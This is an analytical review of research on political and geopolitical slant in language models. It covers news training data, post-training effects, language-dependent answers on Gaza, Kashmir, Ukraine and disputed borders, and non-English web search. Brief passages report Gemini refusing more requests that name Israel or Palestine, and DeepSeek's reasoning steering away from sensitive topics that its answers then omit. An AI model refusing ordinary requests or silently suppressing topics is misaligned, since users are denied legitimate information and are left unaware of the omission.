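The experiment with Llama 2 shows that a model can absorb slant from news that no one designed to influence it. Even ordinary Chinese web pages, which had no common author or message, made its answers more favorable to China. Waight and colleagues also ran a smaller test on vaccination schedules in more than 59 countries and concluded that institutions other than state media, in this case public health bodies, can influence models too. English-language newspapers could therefore pass on their habits of description even if every editor tried to be fair.

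The six studies don't measure how much slant English news passes on, because most of their comparisons treat English as the baseline. If a model's description of Pakistan's government scored 6 out of 10 for favorability in Urdu and 4 in English, the audit would show that the Urdu answer was more favorable. It would not show whether the Urdu text was too favorable, the English text was too critical, or both.

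Waight and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the audit on 30% of the questions, with Spanish and then Chinese in place of English. The results stayed much the same, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese. The link with press freedom therefore did not come from English alone. The English answers may still be slanted, because the Spanish-language press may describe Pakistan in similar terms.

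English text about India includes a great deal of Indian journalism, some of it strongly supportive of the government. Comparing Hindi with English therefore does not separate Indian from foreign coverage, and it may miss slant that India's Hindi and English-language presses share.

Waight and colleagues suggest that an institution will influence models most when it produces a large amount of text, repeats key ideas in consistent wording, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and largely confined to one country. The English-language press easily produces enough text, and news agencies may spread consistent wording, since many websites republish their reports. But English is neither scarce in training data nor largely confined to one country, so a slanted article competes with text from dozens of countries.

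That competition should be weakest where English coverage is thin. If nearly all of a model's English text about a massacre in Burkina Faso comes from two agency reports, the model may have learned only their account of why the massacre happened and who was responsible. The Llama experiment did not test this.

There is some direct evidence from outside the Chinese case that slanted text changes a model's political answers. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites 2023 work by Feng and colleagues, which found that further training on politically biased text can shift a model's political stance. A closer test for regional events would use English articles about the same events from three groups of outlets: Indian, Pakistani, and US and British. Researchers could train one copy of an open model on each group's articles, give every copy the same post-training, and ask about the events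 in English. Since the language would be the same, any difference in the answers would come from the coverage.

Such a test would also need better questions. Waight and colleagues measured whether an answer reflected well on a government, which is only part of framing as Entman defined it. Two answers can be equally critical of Pakistan's government but give different causes for a crisis and recommend different remedies.

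### The developer as a rival source

The main rival explanation is that slant comes from post-training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven open models before and after that stage. They gave each model short invented scenarios about two real countries. In one, a military aircraft from one country enters the other's airspace and the second country shoots it down. The model then had to choose which country had acted more justifiably. The researchers also swapped the countries and reversed the question, to cancel any habit of picking the first answer. They measured favorability as

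favorability = ln P(country) − ln P(other country)

where P is the probability the model gives to each choice. A score of 0 means no preference, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in the country's favor.

Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to neutral. The table shows how favorable the four Chinese models were to China when asked in English.

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
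|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Qwen's developer pretrained it mostly on Chinese text, but the model showed no clear preference for China until after post-training, when the odds in China's favor reached about 18 to 1. Chinese training text therefore does not automatically produce pro-Chinese answers.

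The evidence for a general rule is weaker. Bladon and Bent report that six of the seven models shifted in the direction associated with their developer's country or region. For the three Western models, this shift was against China, not in favor of their own countries. The French model, Mistral, was unfavorable to France when asked in English and favorable only in French. Its English score is also unreliable, because it gave most of its probability to words other than the two possible answers. With only seven models, a count this lopsided would occur by chance about one time in eight. A second test, which also accounted for the size of each shift, gave a chance of about 3%.

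Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the models may have had preferences before post-training that their multiple-choice questions did not bring out. All seven models were more favorable to China in Chinese than in English before post-training, by between 0.06 and 0.81, which hints at such preferences. Post-training did not reliably enlarge this difference. Most of the differences between the two languages were small, and a language model had translated the scenarios, but they run in the direction one would expect if Chinese text carries some slant of its own.

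Waight and colleagues varied the news text and gave every copy of the model the same post-training, while Bladon and Bent kept each model's pretraining fixed and examined what post-training added. Both text and post-training can therefore affect the slant of a model's answers. When Waight and colleagues translated the post-training examples into Chinese in a further version of the Llama experiment, the effect of all three sets of documents shrank. Post-training can evidently weaken a slant that came from text, as well as add one.

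The developer explanation is harder to apply to American models, because OpenAI and Anthropic have no obvious reason to make their models more favorable to China's government in Chinese than in English. They could still cause the difference unintentionally. If post-training is mainly in English, it may teach a model to give critical, carefully balanced answers in English without fully changing its answers in Chinese. To separate this effect from that of news text, researchers would have to vary both the text and the language of post-training in the same experiment.

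### Political content at each stage of training

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared the political content of pretraining and post-training data for OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, open models whose training data is public. They used language models to label a sample of English documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On average, 5.4% of pretraining documents had a political leaning, compared with 2.46% of post-training documents.

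Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in both pretraining and post-training data, but the imbalance was larger in post-training. The pretraining collections contained between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, while OLMo 3's two post-training sets contained 6.3 and 4.5.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models' views on eight policy issues, such as migration and the environment. For each issue, they calculated the stance of the documents as

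stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. The average correlation between the data's stances and the models' was 0.88. For OLMo 3, it was already about 0.9 before post-training and rose only to 0.96 after the first post-training stage. This suggests that OLMo 3's political direction was largely in place before its developer taught it to answer questions.

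The correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests. It rests on only eight issues, and the stances in the four pretraining collections were almost the same, with an average correlation of 0.96. A model would therefore probably match another model's training data nearly as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues make no causal claim. They took their test statements from voting guides for seven European countries, so the results may not carry over to a coup in Niger or an election in Bangladesh.

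*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) examines biases in general, not only political ones. Models showed bias in 17.8% of tests after pretraining, 35.8% after the first stage of post-training and 51.5% after the last. But one component, which the paper calls deep bias, stayed close to its level after pretraining. If political slant behaves the same way, post-training could add most of the slant a user sees, while the slant learned from the pretraining text remains.

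### Do models favor their home countries?

In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) found mixed evidence that models favor the countries where their developers are based, as we would expect if developers were the main source of slant. They asked four models to rate six leaders on a five-point scale. DeepSeek, from China, rated Xi Jinping higher than the American and French models did, and higher still in simplified Chinese, but it consistently rated France's president, Emmanuel Macron, above Xi. The French model, Mistral, did not rate Macron higher than the other models did.

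The ratings did not follow the views of company owners either. Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, rated Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy very highly, although Musk had publicly expressed the opposite view. All four models rated Macron, Zelenskyy and Joe Biden positively. Chang and colleagues suggest that models probably take on the viewpoints of their sources. Either shared English-language news or similar post-training methods could explain why the four models agreed.

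They also found signs of deliberate control. In its reasoning before rating Xi, DeepSeek routinely mentioned avoiding sensitive subjects such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, and those subjects did not appear in its final answers. Waight and colleagues likewise found that DeepSeek-R1 was more favorable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of their questions, in both English and Chinese. The language of the news alone can't easily explain such a large difference in both languages.

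The broadest test, *PowerBench* (2026), measured how often 24 models refused requests that would shift power from one side to another. The researchers expected political bias to follow the developer's country, but American and Chinese models leaned in the same direction on every type of request. They were more willing to help others take power from the United States than to help the United States take power from others, and showed no overall bias for or against China. Refusals mainly reflect what post-training has taught a model to decline, so this result is weak evidence about the framing of news.

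Other work finds that a model's answers depend somewhat on its developer's country as well as on language. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found some evidence that models given contradictory documents in different languages favored the main language of their country of origin. But Chinese and Western models also shared a bias against Russian documents. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three models on the war in Ukraine and found that the balance between pro-Russian and pro-Ukrainian answers varied with the language of the question. Ranking the languages by this balance gave a broadly similar order in all three models, which suggests that the pattern comes more from shared training text than from one company's choices.

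Developers' favoritism toward their own countries is a poor explanation for slant about most events in South Asia, Africa and the Middle East, because the leading models are developed in the United States and China. Developers may still let their governments' alliances influence a model, or train it to avoid taking sides. But loyalty to the developer's own country cannot directly cause a model to adopt India's or Pakistan's account of an attack in Kashmir.

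## Whose account a model gives of a contested event

If a model learned one account of a war from Hebrew text and another from Arabic text, its answers may depend on the language of the question. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, tested this on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. They randomly picked 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from the UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset, a database of violent events. They gave the model the date and place of each airstrike and asked how many people had died, using Hebrew and Arabic for the Israeli airstrikes and Turkish and Kurdish for the Turkish ones. They repeated each question 50 times in each language because the model's answers varied.

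On average, the death tolls were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic (±11 points) and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish (±12 points). The University of Zurich's *User Language Distorts ChatGPT Information on Armed Conflicts*, a news release about the study, describes the Arabic tolls as 34% higher, which understates the gap. If the Hebrew toll is 66 and the Arabic toll is 100, the Arabic toll is about 52% higher.

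These averages leave out evasive answers, in which the model denied that the airstrike had happened or described a different event. Evasive answers were much more common in the attacker's language, and counting them as zero deaths would raise the average difference to more than 50%. In Turkish, the model often described 13 Turkish soldiers dead in a cave, apparently a garbled version of a 2021 case in which the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, killed 13 Turkish captives.

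The descriptions differed as well as the numbers. When the researchers asked what had happened in an Israeli airstrike, the Arabic answers mentioned civilian casualties more than twice as often as the Hebrew ones, and mentioned children being killed six times as often. The word "terrorist" was more than six times as common in the Hebrew answers as in the Arabic ones. In Entman's terms, the Arabic answers tended to present the problem as the killing of civilians, and the Hebrew answers tended to present it as terrorism.

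### Did the model copy the press?

Steinert and Kazenwadel tested the simplest explanation for why GPT-3.5 gives higher death tolls in Arabic than in Hebrew, which is that Arabic newspapers print higher tolls. They collected Arabic news reports from the day of each Israeli airstrike and the three days after it. The tolls in those reports matched the ones in the database, which come largely from international media. GPT-3.5's tolls were well above these in both languages.

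The researchers think the model confused one airstrike with another, and gave the toll of a more famous attack or a running total for several attacks. The deadliest attacks probably get more coverage in the language of the people attacked, which could explain why the tolls were higher in Arabic. If so, a model can give two communities different accounts of an event even when neither one's press has misreported it.

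The researchers found a death toll in a Turkish news report for only one of the 50 Turkish airstrikes. The lack of reported death tolls may be why the model so often denied or confused the events in Turkish. Their news archive contained no Hebrew or Kurdish sources, so they could not compare how each side's newspapers covered the same airstrike. They also didn't ask the questions in English, so the study can't show which side's account an English speaker would have received.

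### Newer models and the war in Ukraine

Steinert and Kazenwadel repeated the test on GPT-4 with ten airstrikes from each conflict and found the same pattern. Nobody appears to have repeated it on a current model. The closest recent work is *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, which asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in September 2026 how far they agreed with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine. Ten statements expressed a pro-Russian view, such as that NATO's expansion bears substantial responsibility for the war, and ten expressed a pro-Ukrainian one. The study used 112 languages and calculated, for each language,

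balance = average agreement with pro-Russian statements − average agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements

on a scale from −100 to 100. The models leaned toward Ukraine in every language, but by different amounts. The balance was −70 in Ukrainian and −45 in Russian, −54 in Swedish and −43 in Mandarin. Current models therefore still change their assessment of a war with the language of the question, although in this case they don't switch sides.

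The study also matched the languages to countries. In countries where the balance was closer to the Russian side, the public tended to view Russia more favorably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and governments tended to give Ukraine less aid (−0.71 across 41 donors). The study suggests that each side's wartime messages may have entered the training text in many languages, but it did not trace any of those messages.

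For some African countries, a Russia-leaning balance may reflect a model's poor grasp of the language rather than sympathy. The Central African Republic had the most Russia-leaning balance of any country, −38. Its official languages are French and Sango. Sango scored −27, so French must have scored about −49, close to the average country. A model that barely understands the statements may give them all similar ratings, which produces a balance near zero. Sango text is scarce, and only software checked the translations. The gap between Russian and Ukrainian is more convincing, because models handle both languages well.

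### Who owns a disputed territory

Who owns a disputed territory depends partly on which government one recognizes, whereas a death toll has a true value even if nobody knows it. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) built BorderLines, a test covering 251 disputed territories and 49 languages. They took the territories from an English Wikipedia list and wrote multiple-choice questions about each one in English and in the main language of each country that claims it. Later papers report a total of 720 questions.

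For Jammu and Kashmir, the question is whether it is a territory of India or of Pakistan, and the languages are Hindi, Urdu and English. Suppose a model answers "India" in Hindi, "Pakistan" in Urdu and "India" in English. (These answers are invented.) BorderLines measures consistency as

consistency = 100 × matching pairs of answers / all pairs of answers

Of the three pairs of answers, only Hindi and English match, so the score is 33. If the model answered "India" in all three languages, or "Pakistan" in all three, the score would be 100.

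A second score measures whether the model tends to favor the country whose language the user writes in:

bias = 100 × (A − B) / B

GPT-4 agreed with Wikipedia about who controls a territory 76.9% of the time when asked in the controlling country's language, and 63.2% of the time when asked in the languages of the other claimants. The first rate is about 22% higher than the second, which gives a bias score of about 22. A model that gave the same answers in every language would score 0.

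Li and colleagues also changed the instructions GPT-4 received before each question. The last column of the table shows how often its English answers agreed with Wikipedia.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Consistency | Bias | Agreement with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the most likely country | 70.8 | 21.6 | 79.5% |
| Answer as a UN peacekeeper | 72.3 | 10.2 | 80.1% |
| Answer as a citizen of a claimant country | 63.7 | 33.8 | 80.1% |
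| Consider religion and language first | 76.3 | 21.5 | 70.8% |

Random answers would give a consistency of 43.5, and GPT-4 did much better, but a one-sentence instruction could halve its bias or raise it by half. This suggests that the model had learned more than one account of many disputes, and that the wording and language of a question helped determine which one it gave.

When asked about the Golan Heights, which Israel annexed in 1981 and most countries regard as Syrian, GPT-4 chose Israel in both Hebrew and Arabic with the plain instruction. With each of the other three instructions, it chose Israel in Hebrew and Syria in Arabic. When it had to consider religion and language, it cited Judaism and Hebrew in its Hebrew answer, and Islam and Arabic in its Arabic answer.

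The wording of the BorderLines question creates some of the difficulty. "Is this a territory of Israel or Syria?" could be about who controls the land or who has a legal right to it, and the instructions to GPT-4 ruled out "unknown" as an answer. Even a careful person might answer differently in two languages if the question suggested control in one and legal right in the other.

A newer test still found the inconsistency. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked 17 models about Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English, and judged 15 of them inconsistent. Only GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5.2 got full marks in both languages. Several Western models did worse in Chinese than in English, which the study attributes to Chinese training text. Qwen3 Max, from China's Alibaba, scored 0 out of 10 in both languages.

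### When a government's news is in front of the model

A model that reads documents before answering can base its account on them instead of on what it learned in training. In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) gave models Wikipedia passages along with the BorderLines questions. When all the passages were in the language of the question, GPT-4o's consistency fell slightly, from 79.9 to 77.2, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 78.6 to 71.7. The consistency of Command-R, a model built to work with retrieved documents, rose from 64.2 to 74.3. It rose further, to 78.7, with passages in English and all the claimants' languages, and the model's bias fell to 5.9, from 28.7 without passages.

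Wikipedia's editions share a policy of neutrality that state media lack. In the WorldStateMedia study, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with state media articles. They compared articles in English, which are mainly for foreign readers, with articles in other languages, which are mainly for domestic readers. They also varied whether the model received articles only from the country associated with the question's language or a selection from all the countries that claim the territory.

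The answers differed most when each question came with English articles from one country. The bias score rose above 100 for two of the four models, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B, which means they agreed with Wikipedia more than twice as often in the controlling country's language as in the other claimants' languages. Articles written for domestic readers also influenced the answers, but less.

Li and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Articles for foreigners may present a government's case more forcefully, or English text may influence models more. The experiment cannot separate the two. Translating the domestic articles into English and repeating the experiment would help, because any remaining difference would come from the content.

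Mixing articles from all the claimants made every model more consistent and less biased, with every kind of article. But it reduced agreement with Wikipedia the most, especially when the articles were written for domestic readers. Across all settings, state media lowered agreement in 8 of 16 comparisons and raised it in 2, while Wikipedia passages raised it in 7 of 8.

Lower agreement with Wikipedia does not necessarily mean lower accuracy. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch compared the 2021 and 2023 lists of disputes and found that 21 of the 181 territories on both had changed between a named controller and "unknown", each time because an editor decided to change it. If a model moves away from Wikipedia's answer after being given both governments' arguments, the arguments may have made its answer less accurate, or the new answer may reflect that the matter was less settled than the list implied.

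A mixed selection may also be far from balanced. WorldStateMedia has so little from Indian state outlets that a model given its articles about Kashmir from both countries would get mainly Pakistan's case. All four models in the experiment are old, and Li and colleagues have not yet repeated the experiment with newer ones.

### Persian and English answers about the war with Iran

The most direct recent comparison of model answers in English and a regional language is *Lost in Translation*, by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organization that campaigns against antisemitism. Between 9 and 30 March 2026, a few weeks after the US and Israeli war with Iran began, researchers asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 eight questions about antisemitism and the war. They asked each model each question ten times in each language, which would produce 640 responses, but they report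 800.

ADL found that every model answered better in English, with longer answers that cited more sources and rejected antisemitic claims more clearly. Asked in English whether Iran spreads antisemitism, Gemini typically answered that the government did so systematically. One Persian answer stated only that the line between criticism of Israel and antisemitic tropes in Iranian media was "sometimes blurred." Asked in English whether US behavior had been "Jewlike," Gemini called the word an antisemitic trope. In Persian, in which the equivalent word is a common insult, it usually treated the question as one about foreign policy.

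Some of the gaps were factual. When asked whether Americans were dying for Israel in the war, Gemini cited American casualties in English, but in Persian it discussed what US involvement might look like if a war broke out. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links, and its Persian answers contained none. If the chatbots searched the web for English questions but not for Persian ones, that would explain both the missing links and the outdated answers. This part of the gap may therefore be weak evidence of what the models learned from Persian text.

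ADL is an advocacy group, and its study investigated antisemitism rather than how chatbots report a war in general. The researchers wrote the questions as if from a user who had already encountered conspiracy theories, and they acknowledge applying a Western framework for identifying antisemitism. They read the Persian answers in machine translation, after another model had summarized the main points, and a native speaker checked only a sample of 20. The study's findings about missing links and failure to mention the war are easier to trust than its judgments about tone.

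The English answers had their own framing. They often called the US operation "Epic Fury," which ADL counts as a sign of better information, but this is also the US government's name for it. An English answer can tell a reader more about what happened and still describe it in that government's terms.

### Is the English answer the US and British answer?

None of these studies shows that a model's usual answer in English is closer to the US and British press than to outlets in the region. To show that, researchers would have to compare a model's text with articles from named outlets about the same event. No published study appears to have done this for Gaza or Kashmir, two of the conflicts most likely to be studied this way. Researchers have mostly studied the press and models separately.

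Kaur and Arora (2025), in *Beyond the Battlefield*, collected about 22,000 news articles on the war in Gaza from October 2023 to February 2024. US and British outlets framed the war in very similar ways. Both wrote about it as a matter of politics and public opinion more often than Middle Eastern outlets, which paid more attention to health, security and international regulation. The three groups also differed in whom they presented as attackers and victims. These differences should be large enough for researchers to detect whether a model's English answers resemble one group's coverage.

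The Middle Eastern group is an awkward standard, however, because it includes Syria's state news agency and Al-Manar, which belongs to the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah, but no Israeli or Palestinian outlets. The categories are also rough because the language model that labeled the articles was often wrong. On articles that people had already labeled, only 39% of its labels were correct, averaged across categories.

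*Media Coverage of War Victims* (2025) searched casualty reports from the BBC, CNN and Al Jazeera English for wording, such as "Hamas-run," that can cast doubt on the source of a death toll. Al Jazeera English never used the phrase "Hamas-run Gaza Health Ministry" in the reports studied. Researchers could count the same phrases in a model's answers, which would be easier than judging the answers' tone.

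In *The Bias in the Machine*, Ram compared three chatbots' answers about Israel and Gaza in Hebrew, Arabic and English, with the English questions sent from the United Kingdom. The answers differed in the facts they presented, whom they held responsible and which sources they used. The chatbots also relied heavily on official state institutions, even when those institutions made disputed claims. A model's account may therefore resemble press coverage because both quote the same official source, such as an army spokesperson, even if the model did not take its account from the press.

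Two other studies of the conflict add little on this point. Attia's *Algorithmic Framing of Conflict* (2026) found that in 2024 Gemini refused more requests when they named Israel or Palestine than when the names were removed. Refusal is a kind of omission, but not one that news text would obviously cause. Ynet's *Ask ChatGPT about Israel* reports that ChatGPT framed Israel differently for users in Israel, the United States, Turkey and Spain. That study comes from Whitebox, which tracks how brands and countries appear in AI answers and so has a commercial interest in finding differences.

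Models can also describe the same conduct differently depending on who is responsible. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models invented scenarios in which one country violates international law against another, then swapped the two countries. Another model compared each pair of answers and scored how unequally they treated the two countries, out of 15 points. Countries in conflict or political tension scored between 0.5 and 2.1 points higher than invented countries and real ones without a recent conflict, depending on the model. Most of the extra difference was in framing and in who was blamed. Because the facts were identical, this difference must come from what the models associate with the countries. The models could have learned those associations from news or from post-training, which Bladon and Bent found to be the main source of such preferences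 in their tests.

The Ukraine study offers some indirect support for a shared Western account, since the models leaned toward Ukraine even in Russian. US and British newspapers lean the same way, but so do most votes at the United Nations. Some of the pro-Ukrainian statements, such as the one about internationally recognized borders, also rest on widely accepted law, so a model could reach the same position without getting it from newspapers.

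### African characters and African news

Evidence on Africa is even thinner. For *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) gave ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot 112 prompts in South Africa between September 2025 and February 2026. Most asked for a story about a character with a South African name. A character called Nompilo Tshuma lived in a poor area and drew strength from her family's sacrifices, while one with the Afrikaner name Schalk had a plan, a bursary and an engineering society to join. McKenna and Tshuma found that the remaining 16 responses, which were about development, left out Global South explanations of the world economy.

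These responses show that chatbots can attach different circumstances to different names, and can present one school of thought as the ordinary explanation of poverty. The study included no news events and did not compare the responses with newspapers, so it does not show how chatbots describe a South African election or a flood. It also collected only one story for each combination of name, prompt and chatbot, so chance could explain any single difference. McKenna and Tshuma attribute the patterns to training text from rich countries, but other sources, including fiction and post-training, could produce the same stereotypes.

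The closest work on South Asia, *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025), has a similar limit. It examined political positions and framing in Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi, using statements from a general political questionnaire. Its results could show how a model discusses religion or minority rights in those languages, but not whether the model adopts Pakistan's account of a particular attack.

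### What a direct comparison would need

The Pahalgam attack would be a good place to start, because its coverage differs in ways that researchers can count. They could collect articles from US and British, Indian and Pakistani outlets, and ask several models in English to describe the attack. For each article and answer, they would record the word used for the attackers, the stated cause, who is blamed and who is quoted. A model would be closer to the US and British press if its answers matched those outlets more often than the Indian or Pakistani ones, and if that gap was larger than the differences among outlets within each group.

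Even a clear match between a model's wording and that of US and British newspapers would not show what caused it. A model that writes "militants," as the New York Times headline did, may have picked up the word from US and British articles, or its developer may have trained it to avoid words that condemn. Testing an open model before and after post-training would help distinguish these explanations. So would testing models on an event for which US and British newspapers used the more condemning word and regional outlets the milder one.

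People should do at least some of the coding of whether a model sounds like the BBC, because models disagree about slant and the result may depend on which model is the judge. *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (2026) had models label BBC articles about Israel and Gaza as left, center or right. Gemini labeled 89% of the wartime coverage neutral, while DeepSeek labeled 49% left-wing. *Geopolitical Parallax* (Yavuz, Kabir and Özkan, 2025) compared Chinese and Western models that turn articles into numerical representations. The Western models gave coverage of Palestine higher scores for subjectivity and positive emotion.

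### Which press should be the standard?

One argument for judging models against the local-language press is that much of what it reports never appears in English. The WorldStateMedia study compared state-controlled outlets in Russia and Ukraine. It found about 216,000 English articles from Russian outlets and 4,000 from Ukrainian ones. Software sorted the facts in those articles into 1,476 topics, of which more than 1,100 contained facts from Russian outlets only. For articles in Russian and Ukrainian, the two sides' totals were much closer, and 236 of 247 topics contained facts from both. Someone who read only the English articles would have learned about Crimea almost entirely from Russian outlets.

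That comparison covers only state-controlled outlets, and the war in Ukraine gets a great deal of other coverage in English. The loss could be more serious for a war that foreign reporters rarely visit, because local reporters may be the only ones who know which militia controls a road, or that the dead in a "clash" were farmers.

The argument against using the local-language press is that it may be censored, partisan or silent. Turkish reports of Turkish airstrikes, for example, almost never give death tolls, so a model that matched the Turkish press on those attacks would leave out the deaths. Private newspapers, like state-controlled ones, can face pressure, particularly in wartime. Governments have reasons to play down the harm they cause, and the groups they attack have reasons to exaggerate it.

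Regions also rarely have just one local-language press. Turkish and Kurdish are both spoken in the region where the airstrikes took place, and Hindi and Urdu are both languages of the dispute over Kashmir, so anyone who wants a model to sound more like the regional press still has to decide which side it should sound like.

This disagreement rests on another, about whether answers should change with language at all. ADL wants chatbots to draw on the same information in Persian as in English, and regards weaker condemnation in Persian as a fault. McKenna and Tshuma object to the spread of Western assumptions, and would be less willing to treat the English answer as the standard for other languages. Both can be right about different questions. A Persian speaker should not have to switch to English to learn that a war has begun, but it is much less obvious whether a chatbot should use an English-speaking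 country's political categories in every language.

A model's account of dates, places and death tolls is best based on the evidence, whichever press reported it first. Where the evidence conflicts, the model can give a range and the source of each figure. On blame and ownership, it can separate what is known from what each side claims, and do so the same way in every language. GPT-4 came close to this on the Golan Heights in 2023. Given the plain instruction in Hebrew and in Arabic, it chose Israel both times but added that other countries recognize the territory as Syrian, a qualification that BorderLines did not score.

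## What models find when they search for regional news

A chatbot with web search can describe an event from this morning's reports even if its training data contains nothing about the place, but its account depends on which reports the search finds. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 48 countries in which 10% of people used chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier. Many of them probably don't ask in English, since OpenAI reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use another language.

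### From question to answer

Suppose someone in Lucknow asks a chatbot in Hindi how many people died in a bus crash that morning. The model first turns the question into one or more search queries, which may be in Hindi, English or both. A search engine compares the queries with its index, a stored copy of web pages, and returns a ranked list. The model chooses some of the pages to read, may search again, and then writes an answer, usually with links. English text can displace Hindi text at any of these steps.

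The first risk is that the model searches in English when the user writes in another language. Peec AI, a company that analyzes AI search for businesses, examined 20 million background searches that ChatGPT ran for more than 10 million prompts, and reported in February 2026 that 43% of the searches for non-English prompts were in English. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Often Switches To English In Fan-Out Queries*, nearly 78% of non-English prompts led to at least one English search. The rate was highest for Turkish (94%) and lowest for Spanish (66%). The prompts came from Peec AI's own platform, so many are probably about brands and products, and the rates for news could differ. An extra English search does no harm if the model also searches in the user's language and reads what it finds.

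The language of the query affects which pages the index returns. *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026) examined the sources cited in Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results. For health questions in English, local institutions made up 4.6% of the sources cited in Malaysia and 16.6% in Japan. For the same questions in the national language, the shares were 42.1% in Malaysia and 57.5% in Japan.

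The local share was also low for English questions in Singapore, at 11.5%, although English is an official language there. Nigeria and Kenya could have the same problem, because much of their press publishes in English. The language of an English question about Lagos doesn't indicate that the user would prefer Nigerian outlets. News searches may differ from health searches, though, because there is more reason to show nearby outlets for a local event.

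Even when a search returns pages in several languages, the model may favor the English ones. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) gave models documents in several languages, all relevant to the question. Every model cited English documents more accurately than those in other languages, and the difference was larger for languages with less text online. The study measured citations, so a model that credited the wrong source could still have taken the right fact from a Hindi page.

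Models also lose some accuracy when they combine documents in several languages. Kerche and colleagues describe a test by Liu and colleagues, who gave models recent news in English, German, Spanish, Chinese and Arabic. The models answered 57.6% of the questions correctly from the original documents and 61.6% when the documents were translated into English. That 4-point gain is small compared with the accuracy models lose when they never find the right page.

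### Same-day questions in six languages

Suzgun and colleagues tested all of these steps together on commercial chatbots. From 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected the top 15 articles each day from six BBC services: US and Canada, Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Turkish, and the French service for Africa. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions a day from each service's articles, in that service's language. Each question asked for a specific detail, such as a date, a place or a figure, and had five answer choices, so guessing would score 20%. Six chatbots answered all 2,100 questions using their own search tools, typically within a day of the articles' publication.

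| Chatbot | English | French | Arabic | Hindi | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6% | 94.9% | 97.7% | 90.0% | 98.0% | 96.3% |
| Grok 4 | 96.9% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 86.0% | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0% | 94.3% | 90.9% | 88.0% | 97.4% | 95.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7% | 90.6% | 91.1% | 82.0% | 90.6% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 85.7% | 87.4% | 75.4% | 86.9% | 85.7% |
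| GPT-4o mini | 74.3% | 72.0% | 70.6% | 54.6% | 68.3% | 74.3% |
| Average | 91.3% | 88.9% | 89.2% | 79.3% | 89.9% | 90.0% |

On average, the chatbots were nearly as accurate in French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish as in English. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 did slightly better in Arabic and Russian than in English. These scores suggest that chatbots are not generally worse at news outside the English-speaking world or at questions in other languages.

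Hindi is the exception, and all six chatbots scored lowest in it. Each chatbot's score in each language is based on 350 questions, so chance could explain a difference of 2 or 3 points, but not a shortfall of about 10 points for every chatbot. The choice of chatbot mattered as much as the language. For example, Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate in Hindi than GPT-5 was in English.

The multiple-choice format makes all the scores higher than the accuracy a user would get. On 6 April, the researchers asked a day's questions both with and without the five options. Average accuracy fell from 86.9% with the options to about 71% without them. The drop was 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 22 for GPT-4o mini, and the ranking of the chatbots stayed the same. GPT-5 lost 32 points in Arabic, a possible sign that multiple choice hides some differences between languages, although that figure comes from only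 25 questions.

The BBC is also easier to find online than most regional newspapers. A story that appeared only in a district paper in Bihar would be a harder test, and so would one in Hausa or Amharic, which the study did not include.

### Why Hindi came last

The chatbots' difficulty with Hindi seems to come mostly from search. When Suzgun and colleagues switched search off, accuracy on the US and Canadian questions fell by 31 to 46 points, to between 51% and 61%. In Hindi, accuracy without search was close to 60%. GPT-5 did about as well in both languages without search, but search added 31 points in English and only 15 in Hindi. A model that could not understand Hindi would have done badly with or without search. However, the Hindi answer options may have been easier to guess.

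The choice of stories explains part of the shortfall. BBC Hindi published more local, transport and education news than the other services, and the chatbots did worse on those subjects in every language. Their accuracy on education stories was still lower in Hindi than in the other languages, so the choice of stories does not explain all of it.

The researchers had three language models sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause.

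| What went wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Found no useful source | 38.8% |
| Found a source on the same topic with different details | 32.7% |
| Gave the answer in a form that could not be scored | 9.2% |
| Replaced the source's facts with its own reasoning | 8.2% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organization | 4.5% |
| Misread the right source | 3.3% |
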